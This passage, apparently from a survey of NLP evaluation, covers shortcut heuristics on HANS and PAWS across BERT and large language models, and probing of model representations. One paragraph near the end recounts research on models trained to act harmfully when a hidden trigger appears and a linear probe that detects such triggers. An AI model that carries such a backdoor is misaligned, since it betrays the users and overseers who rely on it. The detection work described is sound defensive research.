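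The models could have done this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates held back. BERT now rejected every swapped pair, although it had trained on none, but it did worse than before on other templates. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT accepted all such pairs when trained on MNLI alone, but rejected all of them when this template was held back from the added items. Those items still included passive premises labelled "non-entailment", so BERT had probably replaced its old heuristic with a new one, that a passive premise rules out entailment.

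They also tested BERT on sentences from a different dataset, about comparisons like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". The added training raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. BERT had learned something that applied beyond the templates, but was less general than a grasp of who does what to whom.

BERT's MNLI accuracy was 84.1% without the extra items and 84.4% with them. An MNLI score could not have told the two versions apart.

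### One hundred models with the same score

Those two versions had different training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, MNLI, always starting from the same pretrained parameters. The runs differed only in the random initial parameters of the small classifier on top of BERT and the random order of the training items.

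On MNLI's development set, which its makers held back from training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items and wrong on 526.

On HANS they were very different. Here are the results for several templates on which the heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Type of item | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
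|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |

This is the most direct evidence that a score doesn't show which rule a model has learned. When BERT and ESIM behave differently on HANS, the cause could be their design, their pretraining or their different accuracy on MNLI. These 100 models have the same design, pretraining, training items and score. An MNLI score of 84% therefore can't show how a model treats a swapped subject and object, since some of the 100 never reject a swapped pair and others reject most of them.

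All the runs follow the overlap rule to some degree, but they differ in how strongly. Even the best run got only 66.2% on swapped pairs, which is modestly above guessing, so the experiment does not show that some runs learned grammar while others learned a heuristic.

Training searches for parameter settings with a low loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings probably have about the same loss on MNLI, and that the random starting point and the order of the training items determine which one a run ends up with. Models with these settings make similar predictions on sentences like those in MNLI, because the loss depends on them, but their predictions can differ on other sentences. This is a conjecture, but it fits the pattern well.

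### Is HANS a fair test?

One objection is that the HANS items are unnatural. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran". Some templates produce sentences that people misread too, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which readers first take to mean that the actors presented the doctors. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, while workers from the same population had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. So a model's failure on the harder subsequence items is not good evidence of a defect particular to the model.

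This doesn't help with the swapped pairs. "The doctor visited the lawyer" is ordinary English, and BERT did worst on sentences like it. Similar failures occur with more natural sentences. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) tested models that decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The challenge set, PAWS, has pairs with nearly the same words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". RoBERTa-large scored 91.9% on ordinary question pairs. On PAWS, it scored 94.8% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and 23.9% on pairs where it doesn't.

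Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) object in *Beyond Accuracy* that failing on HANS may not mean that a model lacks knowledge, because HANS lies outside the distribution of the training data. Like earlier researchers, they found that BERT trained on MNLI does badly where the heuristics are wrong (32.4% accuracy). They then trained a new linear classifier to sort BERT's unchanged final representations of HANS items into entailed and non-entailed, and it was right 95.6% of the time. Two BERT models from different random starts scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, but the classifiers trained on their representations were almost equally accurate (95.5% and 95.0%).

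Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder, the part of the model that produces the representations, has learned what it needs, but that the classifier on top has its boundaries in the wrong place. MNLI has no items in some regions, so training doesn't correct the boundaries there. If they are right, the large differences between the 100 runs could come mostly from the classifier.

However, a new classifier could score 95% on HANS without any information about entailment as such, by recognising which template an item came from, because every template has a single label. Their control, which shuffles the labels at random, does not rule this out. They report that the method hardly worked on PAWS, where the new classifier scored 61.4% compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels. PAWS has more varied sentences than HANS, so we would expect this drop if template recognition accounted for much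 of the HANS result.

Even if Delbari and Pilehvar are right about what information a model contains, the low HANS scores still show that the model's answers didn't follow from who did what to whom, and that its MNLI score did not reveal this. HANS is weak evidence for the stronger claim that such a model has no information about subjects and objects, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did not make that claim about BERT.

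### Why training leads to heuristics

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss over the training items. For classification, this is normally

loss = (1/N) × Σ −log p(correct label),

where N is the number of items and p(correct label) is the probability that the model gives to the right label of each one. The formula contains nothing about how the model arrives at that probability. A heuristic that raises it on many items lowers the loss just as a correct rule would.

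Counterexamples could correct this, but MNLI has too few of them to affect the average loss much. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of only 1% on all 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule. Each has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so together they add about 0.003 to the average over 392,702 items. For comparison, a model that always gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would have an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. Getting every counterexample wrong would lower accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points.

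The few counterexamples do have an effect if training goes on long enough. Bandel and colleagues compared models after one and six passes through the training data. These are their results for MNLI and the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Overlap right | Overlap wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
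| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Bandel and colleagues infer that models use the overlap heuristic early and stop using it later. This fits BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. BERT-base also stopped using the heuristic, but the average of its two HANS columns rose only from about 50% to 53%, because it began rejecting many entailed pairs as well. Its MNLI score hardly changed over the same period.

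A 2020 study by Tu and colleagues suggests that the rare counterexamples drive the improvement. When the researchers removed the HANS-like items from MNLI, longer training no longer helped.

Models probably also learn heuristics first because some features are easier to extract than others. A model can measure word overlap by matching words between two sentences, but to notice that the subject and object have changed places, it has to work out the grammar of both sentences and compare the roles. The order in which Bandel and colleagues' models learned fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that items supporting the heuristic are eight times as common as counterexamples. These results can't distinguish between them.

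Delbari and Pilehvar tested whether word overlap in the training data causes the failures by removing the link between overlap and label. They sorted MNLI's training items by the percentage of shared words and kept equal numbers of the three labels within each one-percent band, which left about 235,000 items. BERT trained on these items improved from 32.4% to 48.8% where the HANS heuristics give the wrong answer, but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% where they give the right one, and its overall score dropped slightly. They take this as evidence that overlap in the training data is not the main cause of the failures.

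The result may also mean that BERT had too little data from which to learn the correct rule. Balancing the data made the heuristic less useful, and BERT followed it less, but balancing did not add pairs in which word order decides the answer. The 30,000 added HANS-like items both weakened the heuristic and supplied such pairs, and they worked far better.

### The same problem in subject-verb agreement

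Similar heuristics can work for tasks other than entailment, such as subject-verb agreement. A model that had learned to make the verb agree with the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". But in most English sentences, the nearest noun is the subject or has the same number as the subject. If that were true of 95% of sentences, the model could choose the right verb form 95% of the time without having learned what a subject is.

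In the 2016 experiment that Millière recounts, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg sorted their test sentences by how many nouns between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in grammatical number. Sentences with four such nouns are so rare that an average over ordinary text would have hidden their network's failure on them.

The sorted sentences do for agreement what HANS does for entailment, with the advantage that they come from real text.

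### Larger models and more pretraining

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned models of many sizes on MNLI and measured their accuracy on all of HANS. They used two training programs, a standard one from Hugging Face and one of their own.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
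| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points between BERT-tiny and BERT-medium, while HANS accuracy rises by one. Between BERT-base and BERT-large, MNLI accuracy rises by two points and HANS accuracy by 18 with the standard program. So a gain in MNLI accuracy can come with a large change in how a model handles grammar or with almost none.

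Size is only part of the explanation. RoBERTa-base is about the same size as BERT-base and has nearly the same design, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on more text, and it scored 19 points higher on HANS. ALBERT-base has only 11 million parameters because it reuses the same ones in every layer, yet it scored 66.6%, well above BERT-medium.

The two results for BERT-base are another case of models with nearly equal task scores behaving differently. With the standard program, it scored 83.7% on MNLI and 54% on HANS. With Bhargava and colleagues' own program, the same architecture scored 84% on MNLI and averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs. They present the gap as an example of how much results can depend on the implementation.

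To see whether the advantage comes from pretraining, Bandel and colleagues compared how well large and small versions of BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words of new sentences before any fine-tuning. The large versions were 4% to 8% better on probable sentences and 15% to 33% better on improbable ones. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare cases in general, including rare counterexamples to a heuristic. They call this speculation, and the comparison is only indirect evidence for it.

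By 2022, the best fine-tuned models had largely stopped relying on lexical overlap in this test, but the original result still holds for the original model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, trained in the ordinary way, scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, with a spread of 9.8 points between runs. Training it to discount shortcuts that the UNMASK method had found raised accuracy on those items to 54.3%, with an even larger spread, and lowered MNLI accuracy by about a point.

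### Large language models on HANS

The largest models are usually tested without being fine-tuned on MNLI, so they have less chance to learn its particular heuristics. Even so, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the 530-billion-parameter model scored only 51.6% on HANS with no worked examples in its prompt, and up to 73.2% with them.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral without instruction training. These models did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with a few, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Memorised test items probably don't explain the improvement, since the paper found almost no overlap between HANS and the training text it examined.

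Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models on 3,000 items for each HANS heuristic, with no worked examples in the prompts. Each cell below gives accuracy first on items where the heuristic gives the right answer, then on items where it gives the wrong one.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
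| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |

GPT-4 made no errors on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, where BERT had scored 16%, but it still labelled about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs as entailed. Llama 2 13B behaved much like the 2019 models on subsequences and constituents. Mistral 7B had the opposite bias and rejected entailed pairs about half the time, so its high scores on non-entailed pairs are not evidence that it understood the sentences. Even a model choosing at random among three labels would be right on two thirds of the non-entailed pairs.

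Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows the error. Gemini-Pro labeled "The professor recommended the bankers" as following from "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and its explanation was that the two sentences were syntactically identical.

Worked examples did not always help. Llama 2 70B's score on the non-entailed lexical overlap items fell from 40.7% to 3.6% when it was given three examples. Yuan and colleagues took their examples from MNLI, while Madaan and colleagues took theirs from the dataset under test. Examples from HANS can include pairs that contradict the heuristics, which may explain why they were more useful.

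Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Their results support this only in part. Llama 2 70B did worse than the 13B version when the prompt included worked examples, but much better on subsequences and constituents when it didn't. GPT-4 was the best model overall. Madaan and colleagues' results also suggest the opposite.

HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, partly because developers seldom test new models on NLI. GPT-4 solved the lexical overlap items, and models have improved greatly since, so today's leading models probably get nearly all of HANS right. Small models still do poorly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, scored 52.3%, about the same as guessing.

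A test with an invented verb requires the same knowledge as the swapped pairs, but remembered examples help less. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models the verb "blorked" using only active sentences. In one experiment, its subjects were always white things and its objects always red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. They then tested both groups on passive sentences of the form "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", where the red thing belongs in the first blank.

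People did about as well on the passive sentences as on the active ones, but the models, which included Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 2.8B, did much worse on the passives. The models succeeded only when people were the subjects and drinks the objects, so that "blorked" could mean something like "drank". Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' grammar still depends on particular words and meanings.

The active sentences also fit a cruder rule, that white things come first and red things second. A model that learned this rule would get every training sentence right and every passive wrong, much as the overlap rule succeeds on most of MNLI and fails on half of HANS. The largest model in the experiment had 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's far larger leading models.

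## What is probing, and what did it reveal that task scores did not?

BERT may have made errors on swapped subjects and objects because its representations contained no information about who did what to whom, or because the classifier on top didn't use the information they contained. A challenge set can't distinguish between these explanations because it only tests the model's answers. Probing examines the representations themselves. The new classifier that Delbari and Pilehvar trained on BERT's unchanged representations was a probe.

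### How a probing experiment works

A basic experiment has five steps.

1. Researchers collect sentences and label each one for a single property, such as the tense of its main verb.
2. They run the sentences through the encoder and save the vectors it produces. The encoder is frozen, meaning that none of its parameters change during the experiment.
3. They train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector.
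4. They test the classifier on new sentences.
5. They compare its accuracy with baselines, such as always giving the most common label.

Unlike fine-tuning, probing keeps the encoder frozen. If the encoder could change, it might learn the property during the experiment, and a high score would not show that the information was there before.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give its general form, which for a property with several possible labels is

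ŷ = softmax(Wh + b).

Here h is the frozen vector, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For each label, the probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and chooses the label with the highest sum. Some researchers use a slightly larger network instead, which can find properties that no weighted sum reveals.

### A worked example: the tense of the main verb

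Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and used an automatic parser to label each sentence's main verb as present or past. They trained the probe on 100,000 sentences, tuned it on 10,000 and tested it on 10,000, with equal numbers of each tense.

A probe could do well on such data by memorising verbs. If "smiled" were the main verb in both training and test sentences, the probe would only need to learn that vectors with a trace of "smiled" go with "past". Conneau and colleagues prevented this by using each main-verb form in only one of the three sets. To succeed, the probe has to find something that the vectors for "smiled" sentences share with those for "knew" or "walked" sentences.

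The probe was right 89.5% of the time with an encoder trained to translate English into French. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier that uses only sentence length gets 56.5%. A classifier that uses only which words occur gets 77.7%, because the other verbs in a sentence usually have the same tense as the main one.

One of the researchers checked the parser's tense labels on 200 test sentences and found about 85% of them correct. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower, so the probe was about as accurate as it could be with these labels.

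### Why not just use downstream tasks?

One of the three reasons Conneau and colleagues gave for preferring probes is that a probe is a simple test for a single property, which makes the result easier to interpret.

They also argued that biases are easier to control in a simple task. In the tense task, they could use different verb forms for training and testing, and in a task about parse-tree depth, they could choose sentences so that length did not reveal the depth. It's much harder to list, let alone balance, all the cues that might reveal a review's sentiment. But this control is only partial, since a plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, scored 89.1% on tense.

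Their last reason is that the method does not depend on the encoder's architecture. A probe needs only a vector, so researchers can give the same test to networks of different designs. They still use essentially the same procedure on language models thousands of times larger than the encoders of 2018.

### Ten properties and two ways of training

Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. Two concern surface properties, three concern syntax, and five concern what they call semantic information.

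The probing experiments covered three encoders, all small by today's standards. Two were BiLSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions and produce a vector at each word. BiLSTM-last keeps the final vector, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value of each vector entry across the sentence. The third, Gated ConvNet, combines neighbouring words through a stack of filters.

They trained each encoder separately on seven tasks: translation into French, German and Finnish, reproducing the input sentence, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and NLI. The NLI training used about a million pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They also probed untrained encoders with random parameters.

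The table gives the probes' accuracy on BiLSTM-max after two kinds of training.

| Group | What the probe has to identify | Most common label | English-French translation | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 80.1 | 71.7 |
| Surface | Word content: which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 58.3 | 87.3 |
| Syntactic | Word order: whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
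| Syntactic | Tree depth: how many levels the parse tree has | 17.9 | 51.7 | 41.6 |
| Syntactic | Top constituents: the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | 5.0 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
| Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 50.0 | 90.3 | 80.7 |
| Semantic | Number of the direct object | 50.0 | 89.1 | 80.3 |
| Semantic | Odd word: whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 50.0 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
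| Semantic | Clause order: whether two joined clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 75.4 | 66.8 |

In the odd-word task, one sentence contains the phrase "was real or a spoonful", where "spoonful" has replaced "ploy". In the clause-order task, the two clauses of "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one" are swapped, so that the clause about memories comes last.

Conneau and colleagues counted tense and number as semantic because their encoders treated each word as an unanalysed unit. Such an encoder has no access to the "-ed" in "walked", so it has to rely on what the sentence denotes. The researchers admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

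### The better encoder for tasks had less readable grammar

Translation training gave a higher score than NLI training on nine of the ten probes, including tree depth (51.7% against 41.6%). NLI training scored higher only on word content (87.3% against 58.3%). An untrained BiLSTM-max already scored 88.8% on that probe, so it seems that NLI training preserved information about individual words, while translation training made it harder for the probe to recover.

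The ranking was nearly reversed on downstream tasks. Conneau and colleagues trained classifiers on the same frozen vectors for eleven such tasks, and the NLI-trained encoder beat the English-French translation encoder on eight. It scored 84.5% against 79.3% on SICK entailment, and 83.5% against 77.7% on judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The translation encoder did better at sorting questions by type (89.6% against 86.0%) and, by smaller margins, at detecting subjective sentences and paraphrases.

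Someone choosing between the two encoders by downstream scores would therefore usually have picked the one whose vectors revealed less about tense, number and sentence structure. Conneau and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on translation may capture richer linguistic features, but that shallower or more ad hoc features may be more useful for the downstream tasks.

Part of the NLI encoder's advantage probably arises because SICK is itself an entailment dataset, so training on SNLI and MNLI prepares the encoder for it. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, give this explanation for the good SICK results of InferSent, another encoder trained on NLI. But it doesn't explain the NLI encoder's six-point lead on film reviews.

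### Similar scores, different vectors

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models that had nearly equal MNLI scores but gave different answers on HANS. Conneau and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the representations a model computes before it answers. Their three encoders did about equally well on NLI after training on it, but produced very different vectors.

| Encoder trained on NLI | NLI accuracy | Word content | Odd word |
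|---|---|---|---|
| Gated ConvNet | 83.5 | 29.2 | 73.3 |
| BiLSTM-last | 84.0 | 47.3 | 53.3 |
| BiLSTM-max | 85.3 | 87.3 | 62.1 |

These encoders have different designs, so their differences are less surprising than those between the BERT models. Still, the NLI scores give no indication that identifying which word a sentence contained is three times as easy from one encoder's vectors as from another's.

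The researchers also probed the translation encoders after each pass through the training data. Translation quality and the word-content score kept improving, but the other probing scores levelled off early, and the score for sentence length fell. Much of the later improvement in translation therefore came with little gain on the grammatical probes. The probing scores developed similarly for French and Finnish, although the French translations were consistently better.

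### What the downstream tasks reward

To see which properties go with good downstream performance, Conneau and colleagues ranked more than 40 sets of sentence vectors by their scores on each probe and each downstream task. They compared the probe and task rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The better a probe could tell from an encoder's vectors which words a sentence contained (the word content task), the better the encoder tended to do on every downstream task, including sentiment, entailment and paraphrase. Conneau and colleagues conclude that these downstream tasks may not require particularly abstract knowledge, since the words alone help a lot. This fits the SNLI results, where a classifier could get two thirds of the labels right from the words of the hypothesis.

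The word-content probe correlated with the most downstream tasks, followed by the odd-word and clause-order probes, which require the subtlest understanding. Scores on the odd-word probe correlated with scores on SICK entailment but not on SICK's other task, rating how closely two sentences are related.

Scores on some grammatical probes correlated negatively with scores on sentiment and similarity tasks. The SICK dataset may be partly responsible, because it deliberately includes pairs of active and passive sentences with the same meaning, and an encoder that gives weight to sentence structure will place such pairs further apart.

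A correlation across encoders does not show how any one of them solves a task, and this correlation did not hold consistently for other models. Perone and colleagues ran the ten probes on eleven other sets of sentence vectors. The p-mean vectors, which join several kinds of averages of word vectors, scored highest on word content (98.9%) but came first in none of the nine downstream classification tasks. A version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder scored lowest (54.2%) but came first in two. High accuracy on the word content probe was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good downstream results.

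### Probing layer by layer

Sentence vectors became less central once researchers turned to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer computes a vector at every layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers can train a separate probe on each layer and plot where a property is easiest to read.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that two studies from 2019 led researchers to propose that BERT repeats the stages of traditional language-processing software, with syntax in the early layers and meaning in the later ones. It adds that researchers have largely abandoned this line of work because the methods could not disentangle their results.

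The results for newer models are less tidy. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for two properties of individual words. These were the lexeme, which "walk" and "walked" share, and the inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In English, linear probes identified the inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth. They identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers but did worse in later layers.

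Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain the form of the next words, and that models represent the current word's identity less strongly as they take in more context. They also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so the lexeme task may be harder. In either case, this kind of grammatical information is not confined to a particular stage of processing.

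Probes can also read tense easily in recent models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for three tenses and four aspects. Aspect is the difference between "she drives", "she is driving", "she has driven" and "she has been driving". At the best layer, the probes got F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. F1 is a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, and 1.0 is a perfect score.

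These scores cannot be compared directly with the 89.5% from 2018, because Klerings and colleagues kept only sentences with a single, unambiguous combination of tense and aspect. The probes also scored above 0.9 on the embedding layer, where the tokens' vectors do not yet depend on context. So most of the information the probes needed was in the individual tokens, as expected when a sentence contains "will" or "has been". Context helped most with identifying the exact combination of tense and aspect.

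### Reading a whole parse tree

Most probes predict a label. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which is designed to recover the grammatical structure of a whole sentence.

The structure is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rattled", "keys" is linked to "rattled" because it is the subject, and "cabinet" is linked to "keys". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Cabinet" is next to "rattled" in the sentence but two links away in the tree, while "keys" is one link away.

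Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, set out the method. The probe learns a single matrix B such that, for any two words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j.

The matrix picks out the directions in the model's vectors along which the distance between two words matches their distance in the tree. To build a tree from the predicted distances, the researchers connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of links in the correct tree that this procedure recovers.

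Structural probes recover many more links than the same procedure does on the raw vectors, but their accuracy can vary widely between sentences even when the average is good. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They inserted adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link fell by about 40 percentage points when the two words were three words apart. For the most deeply nested links in ordinary text, the probes did no better than the raw vectors.

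Tests of subject-verb agreement have the same weakness when they average over ordinary sentences. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) addresses this weakness in probing by scoring the probe separately for each grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

### Probes on large language models

Probing requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can only use it on models with downloadable weights. It remains a standard tool for those models, and some recent results concern knowledge that their outputs don't show clearly.

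One example is grammaticality. Language models usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one, but probability is a poor guide to grammaticality when the sentences are unrelated. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and a model may well give it a higher probability than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can be told apart more accurately from the models' vectors than from their probabilities.

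Researchers took 50,000 English sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies. On collections of real grammatical errors, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than probability did, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

The probe also worked to some extent in other languages, although its training sentences were all English. The figures below give the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe reached 0.83 for Swedish, 0.70 for Japanese and 0.65 for Russian, compared with 0.66, 0.59 and 0.47 for probability.

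The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, so it was not just a better measure of how likely a sentence is. It also transferred from scrambled English to natural errors in other languages, so it is unlikely to have learned only to spot the kind of damage it was trained on. Its scores are far from perfect, though, and Wang and colleagues claim only that models acquire the distinction "to some extent".

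Other researchers have used probes to locate the information that BERT seemed to lack on HANS. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify a simple sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from a large language model's vector for the full stop.

Probes can also show what a change in training does inside a model. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way to add grammatical information to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The modified models did better on grammar tests, and a structural probe recovered more of the parse tree, mainly from the lower and upper layers.

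### Do better probing scores go with better behaviour?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models whose syntax is easier to read with a probe also have a better command of grammar, as that last result might suggest. For each of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they measured how much of the parse tree a structural probe recovered and how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of minimally different sentences.

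Across the models, the probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant. For subject-verb agreement, it explained almost none. The models' BLiMP accuracies did not differ much, which makes any relationship harder to detect. But a sentence-by-sentence comparison on some of the hardest pairs also found little relationship. The probe succeeded if it found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, and the model succeeded if it chose the right sentence. They both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases.

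A syntax probe does not reliably predict how well a recent model will do on a grammar test, just as a task score was a poor guide to what the encoders of 2018 represented.

### Comparing properties, and uses outside linguistics

The percentages in the table of ten tasks are not on a common scale, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible labels. The scores of 89.5% for tense and 51.7% for tree depth therefore don't show that tense matters more to the encoder. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by reversing the probe. Their "encoding probe" predicts the model's vectors from a list of known features. They then leave out one group of features at a time and measure how much more of the variation in the vectors goes unexplained.

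For BERT, leaving out either syntactic information or information about the words themselves made the prediction worse, but leaving out the word information made it worse by more. BERT's vectors therefore contain syntactic information that these word features do not account for. Shen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends partly on how rich each group of features is.

They also found that a property can be readable from a representation and yet make up almost none of it. After training a speech model to recognise speakers, they could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with some success, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to those layers' vectors.

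Many current probes are unrelated to grammar. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes on every layer of a model at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces the first token of its answer. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment on models that their developers had trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple linear detector, built without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Such a detector can be a useful warning system even if the model never uses the signal it detects, as long as that signal reliably accompanies the danger.

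## When does a successful probe show that the representation encodes the property?

A probe's accuracy is a score on a test set, so cues can inflate it just as they inflate scores on SNLI. Delbari and Pilehvar's classifier, for instance, may have recognised the HANS templates instead of entailment. A probe also learns from thousands of labelled examples of the property, so some of its success may come from this training and not from the representation.

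### Cues in the probing data

Conneau and colleagues prevented their tense probe from memorising verbs, but another cue remained. In 95.2% of their test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore get nearly all the items right by picking the most common tense, without finding the main verb. This explains why averaged word vectors did about as well on tense as the translation encoder.

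The same cue is weaker for number. The subject's number is the majority number in 75.9% of sentences, and the direct object's in 78.7%. On these two tasks the translation encoder beat the averaged vectors by eight and nine points, which is better evidence that its vectors reflect sentence structure. For tense, a challenge set made up of the other 4.8% of sentences would be more informative than the full test set. In "He says that she left and never called", for example, the main verb is in the present tense and the other verbs are in the past.

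Errors in the labels can also make probe scores misleading. Conneau and colleagues spot-checked the labels and found that the automatic parser had labelled only 88% of subjects and 86.5% of objects correctly for number. A probe that tracked the real grammar could not score much higher. Yet the probes scored 95.1% on both tasks with an encoder trained to write out parse trees. The trees in that encoder's training data came from the same parser, and the researchers conclude that the encoder had learned to copy the parser's mistakes. On the odd-word task, which doesn't depend directly on the parser, this encoder did no better than the translation encoder.

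Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for cues in 17 edge probing datasets. In edge probing, the probe gets only the vectors for one or two words or phrases and has to label them, for example with a part of speech. Almost all the datasets repeated many training items in the test set. Recalling the label from training would be enough to answer 98% of the test items in the OntoNotes part-of-speech dataset, but only 3% in a dataset about relations between nouns.

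### Encoders that have learned nothing

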